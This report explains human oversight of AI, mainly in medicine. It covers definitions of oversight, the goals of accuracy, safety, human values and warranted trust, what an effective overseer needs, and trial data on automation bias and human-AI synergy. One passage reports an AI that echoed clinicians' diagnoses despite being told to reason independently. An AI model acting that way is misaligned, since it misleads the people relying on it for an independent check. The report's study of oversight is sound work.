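# Human oversight of AI: what accuracy, safety, human values and public trust each require of overseers

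## What human oversight is and the four reasons given for it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that an organisation assigns people to monitor an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. Laws and ethical guidelines now call for these overseers in fields such as medicine, hiring and policing, where a bad decision can do serious damage. An overseer may be a radiologist who checks an AI system's reading of a scan, or an auditor who reviews the system's logs long afterwards.

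*Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes two hospitals in the same town that are short of staff and use an AI tool named DocBot to draw up treatment plans. AutoMedica has automated the whole process, while at BetterTogether doctors review DocBot's plans and may change them. Most people would probably rather be patients at BetterTogether, where the doctors might serve four purposes. They might correct plans that are wrong, or stop a dangerous plan before anyone acts on it. They might listen to a patient, explain the plan to her and answer for it if it turns out badly. Their presence might also simply make the hospital easier to trust. A doctor could do any one of these jobs well and another badly. For example, patients may still trust a hospital more because it has a doctor, even if that doctor signs every plan unread.

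### What counts as human oversight

This report uses the definition of human oversight from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twenty researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. "Deliberate" means that somebody has explicitly given a person the job and trained her for it. A nurse who happens to notice an odd dose helps the patient, but under this definition she is carrying out oversight only if the hospital made such checks part of her work.

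Human oversight consists of monitoring and intervention. Monitoring means observing the system's behaviour and outputs against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or the norms of a profession. Intervention means acting on what monitoring finds. An overseer may correct an output, halt a process, flag a case, refer a decision to a superior or have the system retrained. Overriding the system means replacing its output with another.

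Gaube and colleagues illustrate this with an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage, which a radiologist uses to help read the scan. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual change in the model's performance. Overseer is a role in this scheme, and one person can have several roles. For example, a radiologist who uses the tool, overrides a wrong result and reports the pattern of errors to others is both a user and an overseer.

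Researchers disagree somewhat about how broadly to define human oversight. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) understand it as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence its operation or effects. They exclude monitoring a system's performance and making engineering decisions, even when the person overseeing the system also does them. Gaube and colleagues include developers who watch for drift and retrain the model. One practical reason for the broader definition is that some faults, such as a tool serving one group of patients worse than another, may be visible only across many cases, and not to a doctor who sees them one at a time.

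Guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019 use an older shorthand, people "in" or "on" the loop. A person in the loop takes part in every decision the system makes, as the doctors at BetterTogether do if they review every plan. A person on the loop monitors the system's overall operation, like someone in a control room who watches a fleet of self-driving cars and takes no part in most of what they do.

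The shorthand describes where people stand, whereas *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) classifies overseers by what they can still change. Oversight is first-degree if a person has counterfactual influence, meaning that their involvement could change the initial decision. Examples are a doctor who weighs a suggested treatment before prescribing it and a judge who considers a risk score before ruling on a defendant. Second-degree oversight begins after the initial decision is made, when reviews, audits and appeals can correct or reverse it.

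Both degrees can apply to a single decision. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, software removes much of the content that breaks the rules and sends a smaller share to human moderators. The moderators are first-degree overseers as long as their judgment decides whether a post stays up. The Oversight Board sits above them and hears appeals. In 2022 it restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that Meta's partly automated system had removed. The degree of oversight matters a good deal to the person affected, because an appeal can put a cartoon back on Facebook, but a successful complaint does much less for a patient who has already had the wrong operation.

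When a system is fully automated, people can act only before it goes into use or after it has decided. For example, software might refuse credit card payments when the probability of fraud passes a set threshold. Once the developers have fixed the threshold, nobody judges any particular payment. The developers have influenced every refusal, but it would be odd to say that they oversee the system merely because they built it. Laux would decide case by case whether developers count as first-degree overseers. He would give them oversight duties where a system keeps changing in use and its users could not oversee it effectively by themselves.

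### Four goals and four tests of success

Laux names four things that people expect overseers to do: increase the accuracy of AI systems, increase their safety, uphold human values and build trust in the technology. He collects these goals from legal scholarship and European policy documents. In his introduction he lists only three rationales, because he groups accuracy, which he calls "performance" there, with safety. The two fit together because a more accurate system will usually hurt fewer people.

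But the corrections that most improve accuracy may not be the ones that most improve safety. Suppose that DocBot gets 90 plans in 100 right, that nine of the wrong plans would each keep a patient on a mild drug for an unnecessary week, and that the tenth would kill. A doctor who corrects the nine but misses the tenth raises accuracy from 90 to 99 per cent, and a patient dies. A colleague who catches only the fatal plan raises accuracy to just 91 per cent but prevents nearly all the harm. Accuracy counts every error equally, whereas safety depends on how much harm each error does. Some of the most important safety measures, such as switching the system off, don't improve any output at all.

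Laux lists legitimacy, accountability, dignity, autonomy and agency under human values. Oversight succeeds here when the system's use respects people's rights and treats them as persons. A correct and harmless treatment plan can still fail this test if nobody would explain it to the patient or hear her objection. This kind of success is also the hardest to measure. Laux observes that avoiding deaths and injuries should be an uncontroversial benchmark for safety, but showing that overseers protect fundamental rights first requires agreement on what a good outcome is, such as what makes an algorithm's decisions fair. He warns that written justifications for using AI can create an illusion of certainty on such questions.

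Trust is an unusual goal because it concerns people who may never meet the overseer. Laux says that, for a regulator, trust is an end in itself because people who trust a technology are more likely to use it, and their use brings the economic and social benefits its promoters claim. This reasoning would apply even to undeserved trust, but Laux argues that if the oversight does not work, trust in the system is misplaced and may harm the people who place it. The proper goal is therefore warranted trust, meaning public confidence that matches the actual reliability of the system and its oversight.

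BetterTogether could fail that test in several ways even with doctors present. In-Mind describes a hypothetical case in which patients trust a diagnosis more because a doctor approved it, although her approval made it no more accurate. Patients may also assume that the doctor can explain DocBot's reasoning when she understands it no better than they do, or that she can change the plan when the hospital has given her no authority to. Oversight is nominal when the overseer is present but cannot or does not change anything. Nominal oversight is worse than none if it persuades patients to drop precautions they would otherwise have taken.

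Gaube and colleagues assess the effectiveness of oversight by one test instead of four, namely whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm from the system's operation. Their examples of risk include unfair, discriminatory, degrading and privacy-violating outcomes, so the test covers much of what Laux calls values. They distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective: a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits (handover), a person spots inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it (error detection), or person and system together do better than either would alone (synergy). Accuracy is also part of their account, since synergy is a standard of performance as much as of safety.

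Gaube and colleagues' measure of effective oversight, however, does not include public trust. A hospital whose doctors prevented every injury would have perfectly effective oversight by this measure, even if no patient trusted that oversight.

Sterz and colleagues likewise take risk mitigation as the main objective. They set aside alternatives including accuracy, trust, autonomy and accountability, though they say that at first sight none of these inherently conflicts with their proposal. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Langer and Baum worked on both papers and Laux is one of the twenty people who wrote *Keeping an Eye on AI*. The EU AI Act also states the aim of oversight in terms of risk, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. A single measure appeals to anyone who has to test whether oversight works, but measuring only risk would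 miss cases in which patients trust the hospital more without being any safer.

### What an effective overseer needs

Whatever the goal of oversight, having a person present is not enough to achieve it. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective, meaning she can reliably reduce risk, if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much of it an overseer needs depends on the setting. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that staff can disregard the ranking and report problems to the tool's supplier. An overseer has no causal power if the stop button does not work or if everyone in the office ignores the overseer's decisions. Sterz and colleagues call such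 ineffective options pseudo-options.

Epistemic access means that the overseer knows enough about the situation to make the decision required. A doctor reviewing DocBot's plan has it if she can tell that the plan endangers this patient and knows what she could do about it. Sometimes the necessary knowledge is social or cultural rather than technical, since a person who does not understand the relevant norms cannot recognize some risks.

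Self-control means that the overseer can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion and boredom can both take it away. If watching a fleet of self-driving cars is so uneventful that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders, the oversight fails, however good the controls and displays are. Even a split-second reaction can show self-control in this sense, as when someone hits the stop button just before a robot injures a colleague.

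An overseer has fitting intentions if she wants to do what the role is for. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He has the power, knowledge and self-control to oversee the system well, but he uses them to do harm. Ordinary conflicts of interest can also do damage. For example, a personnel manager's duties conflict if she must invite only the best candidates and also guard against unfairness, but can only fix an unfair shortlist by adding applicants who look weaker on paper.

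According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for something. They therefore summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this view, a doctor who has no authority to change DocBot's plans, or who cannot tell that a plan is wrong, is not morally responsible for failing to stop it, even if she signed it.

The conditions rest on argument rather than experiment, and words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" leave a lot open. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness because different jobs require different amounts of knowledge and power. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so an effective overseer is one who is effective enough for her setting, but they do not try to settle how much is enough. They do not count competence as a fifth condition, because they think it matters by making the others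 easier to meet. The four conditions do not fully secure warranted trust, because they all describe the overseer, and warranted trust also depends on what the public knows about her.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Epistemic access is fragile, because an overseer has to judge when to believe the system, and people can get this wrong in either direction.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Sterz and colleagues quote earlier research that describes people using the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A doctor at BetterTogether shows this bias when she approves DocBot's plan without opening the patient's record. It begins as a lapse of attention, but if nothing bad happens for a while, it can become what psychologists call learned carelessness. Her self-control or intentions may then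 be at fault as well as her knowledge.

The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm is more accurate than the human alternative. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), in which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied people choosing between a human forecaster and a statistical algorithm. A doctor who rejects a good plan because she saw DocBot make a mistake last week may be showing this aversion.

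Automation bias leads doctors to approve DocBot's wrong plans, while algorithm aversion leads them to replace its right ones. Replacing right plans is one way a human check can leave patients with worse plans than DocBot alone would have given them. Training doctors to be more suspicious of DocBot should reduce automation bias, but it may well increase algorithm aversion.

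## Accuracy: when a human check removes more errors than it adds

Overseers outside medicine also accept wrong outputs and replace right ones. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023), a policy brief from the German economic research institute ZEW, gives examples of both. Police in the United Kingdom assumed that a facial recognition system identified suspects correctly three times as often as it did. Judges in the United States have commonly overruled algorithms in ways that harmed defendants. Stevenson and Doleac (2022) found that if judges had followed the algorithms' recommendations, they would have jailed considerably fewer people without endangering the public.

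A human check improves accuracy if the overseer corrects more errors than she introduces. This is hard when the system is already good, because she has few wrong outputs to correct and many right ones she could make wrong.

### The break-even condition

Three rates determine the result. System accuracy (a) is the share of outputs that the system gets right with no human check. The correction rate (c) is the share of its wrong outputs that the overseer turns into right ones, and the wrongful-override rate (f) is the share of its right outputs that she turns into wrong ones. After review, the right outputs are the ones that were right and stayed right, a(1 − f), plus the wrong ones that she corrected, (1 − a)c. Accuracy after review is therefore:

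a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

Review helps only if this is greater than a. Subtracting a from both sides leaves (1 − a)c > af, so she must correct more outputs than she spoils. Rearranging gives the condition:

c/f > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the number of right outputs for each wrong one. The left-hand side measures how much more likely the overseer is to correct a wrong output than to spoil a right one.

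Suppose that DocBot gets 90 per cent of its plans right, and that a doctor corrects 30 per cent of the wrong plans and spoils 5 per cent of the right ones. In 1,000 plans she corrects 30 and spoils 45, so accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.885. A more careful doctor corrects the same 30 plans but spoils only 2 per cent of the right ones, or 18, which raises accuracy to 0.912. Because DocBot produces nine right plans for each wrong one, a doctor raises accuracy only if c/f, the rate at which she corrects wrong plans divided by the rate at which she spoils right ones, exceeds 9. The ratio is 15 for the careful doctor and 6 for the first doctor, whose judgment might look good to an observer even though she lowers accuracy.

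Now suppose the hospital buys a better version of DocBot, which gets 99 per cent of plans right. In 1,000 plans the careful doctor now corrects three and spoils about 20, so accuracy falls to about 0.973. Even if she corrected all ten wrong plans, she would still add more errors than she removed. If she corrected 30 per cent of them, she could spoil only about three right plans in every 1,000 before accuracy fell. Working just as well as before, she improves any system that is less than about 94 per cent accurate and worsens any that is more accurate.

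A better system therefore needs a more discriminating overseer. This calculation probably overestimates her, because it assumes that c and f stay the same as the system improves. The remaining errors may be harder to spot, and people may check a better system less. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on people working with AI, describes a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua. Recruiters who had a higher-quality AI tool evaluated résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than those whose tool was deliberately imperfect.

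The overseer's own skill also matters, but its effect depends on when she overrides the system. Suppose she would be right in a share h of cases, whether or not the system is right. If she always uses her own answer, c equals h, f equals 1 − h, and accuracy after review is h, so she improves on the system only if she is more accurate than it is. A less accurate overseer can still help, but only by leaving most outputs alone and stepping in mainly where the system is weak.

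### How radiologists and doctors respond to wrong advice

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues lets us work out c and f for real radiologists. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for such images. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

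The table turns these results into the rates used above. The last two columns apply the formula to the system in the experiment, which was right on 28 of the last 40 mammograms (a = 0.70), and to a hypothetical system with a = 0.90.

| Radiologists | c | f | c/f | Accuracy after review, a = 0.70 | Accuracy after review, a = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
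| Moderately experienced | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.3 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Very experienced | 0.46 | 0.18 | 2.6 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Needed to break even | | | | c/f above 2.3 | c/f above 9 |

Only the very experienced radiologists improved on the simulated system, and only slightly. All three groups would have made the better system much worse. The figures do not apply directly to hospitals, because the AI product was not real and the ten perfect suggestions at the start encouraged the radiologists to trust it. But the experiment shows that experience can determine whether review helps, and may not be enough on its own.

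Training in AI does not remove the problem either. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70 per cent of doctors in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

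Doctors given ChatGPT recommendations without errors scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3 per cent for those whose recommendations contained errors. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases, against 76.1 per cent for the other group. The errors lowered doctors' performance even though they were free to ignore ChatGPT.

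These doctors may still have been a useful check on a very bad system. If the group with flawed advice did as well as the other group on the three unaltered cases, its doctors must have got about 62 per cent of the altered cases right. Counting the altered recommendations as wrong and the rest as right, the advice was 50 per cent accurate and the doctors were 76 per cent accurate. This is a rough estimate, partly because some doctors never looked at the recommendations. However, a system that is wrong half the time is easy to improve on. If the doctors had corrected wrong advice and overridden right advice at these rates, they would have worsened any system that was right more than about 87 per cent of the time.

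The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. A 2023 study that did include a baseline without AI, reported by the trade publication McKnight's Senior Living, shows that it can be. Clinicians working alone were 73.0 per cent accurate. A standard AI model raised this by 2.9 points, or 4.4 points if it came with explanations, while a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased model's predictions recovered only 2.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

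Doctors may also fail to use good advice. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with access to OpenAI's language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning. Doctors without it scored 74 per cent, and the model alone scored 92 per cent.

### People, AI and the two together

Results like these depend heavily on the task, the people and the AI system, so generalising from any one of them is risky. The largest attempt to combine such results is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, which covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers as of October 2026. An effect size here is one measured difference in performance, for example between doctors who had a chatbot and doctors who did not.

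The experiments measured performance in different ways, including accuracy, speed and creative quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. It also includes a slight correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means that one group's average was better by half a standard deviation.

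People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.53 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). But only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI system alone. In those, people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, with a g of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), so there was no synergy on average. Both results can hold because AI can improve people's work even when the AI would do better without them. A hospital that compares its doctors only with and without DocBot would see the improvement but couldn't tell whether DocBot did better by itself.

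These averages are a poor guide to any particular hospital because the results differed by much more than chance would explain. This heterogeneity accounted for about 93 per cent of the variation in the first comparison and 94 per cent in the second. When Vaccaro and colleagues excluded outlying experiments, the shortfall shrank from −0.35 to −0.20.

AI agents did most of the review. Agents built on OpenAI's models followed a plan the researchers had registered in advance. They screened 15,495 records, selected 2,403 for full review, kept 420 papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. An auditing agent built on a model from another company, Anthropic, agreed with 90 per cent of a sample of screening decisions and 83 per cent of decisions to include a paper. It also checked the data from 30 papers and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample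 sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues call their own checks a sanity check, and warn that models from different companies may make similar errors.

Most of these experiments study collaboration rather than dedicated oversight. A paper qualified if it tested a person working on a task with a generative AI system, which produces content such as text or images. Someone writing a story with a chatbot fits that description, but her job is not to check the chatbot, so a correction rate would mean little. The shortfall is therefore indirect evidence about oversight. It gives a reason to doubt that adding a person improves accuracy, but does not estimate how much accuracy a trained overseer would add or remove.

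*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier meta-analysis, is closer to oversight in one respect. In more than 95 per cent of the systems it covers, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI system's input. It includes 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. The pattern was similar: people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The shortfall was clear in tasks where people chose from fixed options (g = −0.27). In tasks where they created something, the combination did slightly better, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

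One of its examples compares two tasks that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI. In the first, participants had to spot fake hotel reviews. Alone, the AI was 73 per cent accurate and people were 55 per cent accurate. Together they reached 69 per cent, so even if people corrected none of the AI's errors, they must have changed more than 5 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. In the second, participants classified pictures of birds. People were better at this than the AI, with 81 per cent accuracy against 73. Together they reached 90 per cent, so people must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors.

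The full 2024 data showed the same reversal. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat either alone (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging whether to trust themselves or the AI. This is plausible, though the experiments did not test it directly.

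The 2026 results give the reversal less support. In the newer experiments, people with AI beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when people were. When people are stronger, synergy means beating people alone, so a gain like the one in 2024 should have appeared in that comparison. The bird example may therefore overstate how reliably people who outperform an AI gain from working with it.

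Medical Economics, a magazine for doctors, cites a 2025 review of 52 studies that found teams of doctors and AI did not outperform medical AI alone.

### What makes an overseer more discriminating

An overseer can improve on a system that is generally better than she is if she has information it lacks. Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she stopped taking a drug months ago, but her electronic record still lists it. If the doctor changes DocBot's plan for that reason, she is using a fact that DocBot didn't have. Such overrides should raise c with little effect on f. When the doctor and the system work from the same scan, the doctor has to read it more accurately than the system does. In a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, which Margondai and colleagues cite, radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings.

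Support for the value of extra information comes more from this argument than from direct tests. Walter cites a 2020 field study by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which staff overruled many of an algorithm's wrong scores. This shows that overseers can catch errors in real work, but not that they did so because they had information the algorithm lacked.

It may also help if the overseer reaches her own answer before she sees the system's. Her judgment is then independent, and she can take any disagreement as a reason to look again. But this takes time on every case, and a doctor who has already settled on an answer may stick to it when the system is right.

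*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and Chen, provides some evidence on whether clinicians should give their opinion before or after seeing the AI's. The trial involved 70 clinicians and an AI system that compared its own assessment with the clinician's and commented on the differences. Clinicians were 75 per cent accurate with conventional resources, 82 per cent when they gave their opinion before the AI did, and 85 per cent when they saw the AI's opinion first. Accuracy was higher with AI in either order, but the trial gives no sign that judging first was better.

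One reason may be that the AI's opinion was not independent. *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, from The Brighter Side of News, reports that in a sample of 58 cases from the trial, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's output 48 per cent of the time when the clinician went first, against 3 per cent when the AI went first. The AI tended to echo the clinician even though it was instructed to reason independently. A hospital that wants two independent opinions probably has to keep the clinician and the AI from seeing each other's diagnoses until both have finished.

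Feedback on past decisions is another promising aid, because an overseer who never finds out which of her overrides were right has little chance of learning when to trust herself. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical study had a single session with about 30 trials and no practice. Only ten of the 74 papers gave participants feedback on the right answers.

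In the studies with feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12). In the studies without feedback, they did slightly worse (g = −0.17). Neither result is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right. An explanation can make a wrong answer sound convincing, but feedback can teach people to discount such explanations. However, none of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so some other difference between the studies might be responsible.

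A separate online experiment by Biermann, Horton and Walter tested feedback directly. As Walter describes it, a simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more participants notice the bias but did not improve their decisions. Feedback on past decisions improved both. Noticing that an output is wrong and knowing the right answer are separate skills, and an overseer needs both to raise c. Walter thinks feedback will work best where the task, the algorithm and the person stay the same. It will work less well where the truth takes years to emerge or never does.

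Overseers might also benefit from being told which outputs to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors trained in AI. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which came with deliberate errors. Some doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, which combined ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot separate the traffic light's effect from the benchmark figure's, but only the traffic light could help a doctor decide which recommendation to check.

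The same idea extends to dividing the work so that people review only the cases where the system is weak. If the better DocBot, which is 99 per cent accurate, draws up 10,000 plans, 100 of them will be wrong. If the careful doctor reviews them all, she corrects 30 and spoils about 198. But if DocBot can pick out 500 doubtful plans that include 80 of the wrong ones, and she reviews only those, she corrects 24 and spoils about eight. Her skill is the same in both cases, but DocBot is only 84 per cent accurate on the doubtful plans, so her check removes more errors than it adds.

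In the 2026 meta-analysis, synergy was higher when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for future experiments, since studies that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways. Their 2024 analysis found only three experiments that had assigned separate sub-tasks in advance. Dividing the work also requires a way to tell which cases are doubtful. Language models' stated confidence may be a poor guide, since Margondai and colleagues cite research in which it was mostly between 80 and 100 per cent whether or not the models were right.

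### AI-supported breast screening

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a large trial in Sweden, divided the work of breast cancer screening between radiologists and an AI system. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists still read every image but spent more time on the riskier ones.

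*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's final results. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readings without AI. Their main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening or within two years. Counting them is a way to find out what the radiologists missed.

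Women screened with AI support had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 for those screened without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the result showed that AI-supported screening was not materially worse. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent, a difference that chance would not easily explain. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the method also found 29 per cent more cancers at screening and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

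These are impressive results from ordinary clinical work, but they compare radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not. MASAI had no group in which the AI system read mammograms alone, so it cannot show how much accuracy the radiologists added. Another Swedish study, led by Karin Dembrower and covered in AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*, did test AI alone. It found that AI alone and AI with one radiologist both performed about as well as two radiologists. If the same held for the system in MASAI, some of MASAI's success might have been possible with fewer human readings, or even none.

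Screening also shows a limit of accuracy as a measure. The figures from MASAI's control group imply that about seven women in 1,000 had cancer, so a system that declared every mammogram clear would be more than 99 per cent accurate but miss every cancer. Gommers and colleagues therefore report missed cancers and false alarms separately, and an assessment of safety has to weigh errors by the harm they do.

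### What accuracy requires of the overseer

If accuracy is the only goal, an overseer should override the system when her answer is more likely to be right than the system's, given everything she knows about the case. For a yes-or-no decision, this means being more than 50 per cent sure that the system is wrong. If the system is 99 per cent accurate, she should start out only 1 per cent sure that it is wrong. To justify an override, she needs evidence that is more than 99 times as likely to turn up when the system is wrong as when it is right. A vague sense that the plan looks odd will rarely be that strong, but a blood test that DocBot never received might well be.

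To apply this rule, she has to know roughly how often the system is right and which kinds of case it tends to get wrong. She also needs a realistic idea of her own accuracy, and most people can get that only by learning how their past decisions turned out. She needs enough skill to find the right answer as well as to suspect the wrong one, and to keep up that skill even if the system does most of the work. When she suspects an error but cannot correct it, ordering a test or asking a colleague is usually better than guessing.

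An accurate overseer also has to be willing to leave correct decisions alone. A doctor who reviews a very good system should approve nearly every plan, so she may be hard to tell apart from a colleague who approves them all without reading them. Her hospital gives her a reason to spoil correct plans if it judges her by how often she intervenes, and a reason to let wrong ones through if it penalises her for every disagreement with the system.

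Some overseers cannot meet this standard, however conscientious they are. A hospital whose doctors fall short of it could give them better information or have them review only the doubtful plans. If neither brings c/f above the break-even point, letting DocBot's plans stand would be more accurate, and the hospital would need a reason other than accuracy to keep a doctor in charge.

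## Safety: recognising danger and stopping the system in time

Safety can be a reason to keep human oversight even when it lowers accuracy. If a doctor overseeing DocBot prevents some fatal doses but causes a larger number of delays and extra blood tests, she makes the system safer even though it makes more mistakes overall.

### How much suspicion justifies a stop

Suppose the doctor thinks that a plan has a probability p of being dangerous, and she can either stop it or let it go ahead. Stopping a safe plan has a cost C, such as an hour's delay and a second opinion. Letting a dangerous plan through causes a loss L. On average, stopping the plan costs (1 − p)C and letting it through costs pL. She should stop it when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

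p > C/(C + L)

When the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half, the same as in the accuracy rule for yes-or-no decisions. If a missed danger is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop (L = 1,000C), the threshold drops to 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent, so she should stop many plans that are almost certainly fine.

Suppose DocBot draws up 10,000 plans, of which 10 are dangerous. The doctor stops nine of the dangerous plans, but also about 500 (5 per cent) of the safe ones, so more than 98 per cent of her stops are needless. Her stops are still worthwhile overall if missing a dangerous plan is more than about 56 times as bad as stopping a safe one. If the two errors were equally bad, she would add about 500 errors to remove nine. If missing a dangerous plan is 1,000 times as bad, she prevents as much harm as 9,000 needless stops would cause, while making about 500.

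She still has to tell dangerous plans from safe ones reasonably well. If she stopped all 10,000 plans, she would prevent harm worth 10,000C at a cost of 9,990C, so the hospital would gain only 10C.

In practice, C and L are hard to estimate, and C can itself include harm. A stroke patient may suffer if a doctor delays the right treatment, and a car that brakes hard for a plastic bag may cause a crash behind it. Anyone who sets an alarm or a stopping rule puts a relative value on these harms, even if they never write it down.

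The formula also assumes that a stop always prevents the harm. If a stop works only with probability q, the threshold rises to C/(C + qL). With L at 1,000C and a stop that works one time in ten, stopping is justified only when the chance of danger is at least 1 per cent, instead of 0.1 per cent. If the stop always comes too late, q is zero and stopping has no benefit.

### The race against the harm

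To prevent harm, an overseer has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and do it. The system then has to reach a safe state. All of this must finish before the harm happens:

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) + t(safe state) < t(harm)

A doctor who reads DocBot's plan in the evening may have all night to stop it before a nurse gives the first dose. Someone supervising a self-driving car may have only two seconds, including the time the car takes to brake.

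*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, is the classic account of why people struggle to recognise danger and intervene in time. Engineers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, then ask a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Drawing on earlier studies of vigilance, Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Making the computer fail more often might keep the operator alert, but the operator would then stop trusting it.

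Overseers also need time to understand what a system is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Operators who have to take over from an automatic system in a hurry start with almost none of this knowledge. They may also be out of practice, since skills fade without use. Yet they take over when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most investment in training, because their operators get so little practice at work. A hospital or factory also cannot save money by hiring unskilled people merely to watch, because they would not know what to look for, as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) points out in a discussion of Bainbridge's paper.

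How long the last step takes depends on what counts as a safe state. Many industrial processes can simply shut down, but an aircraft in the air has to keep flying while the crew works out the problem. Bainbridge thought people could handle a shutdown if they had several minutes. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

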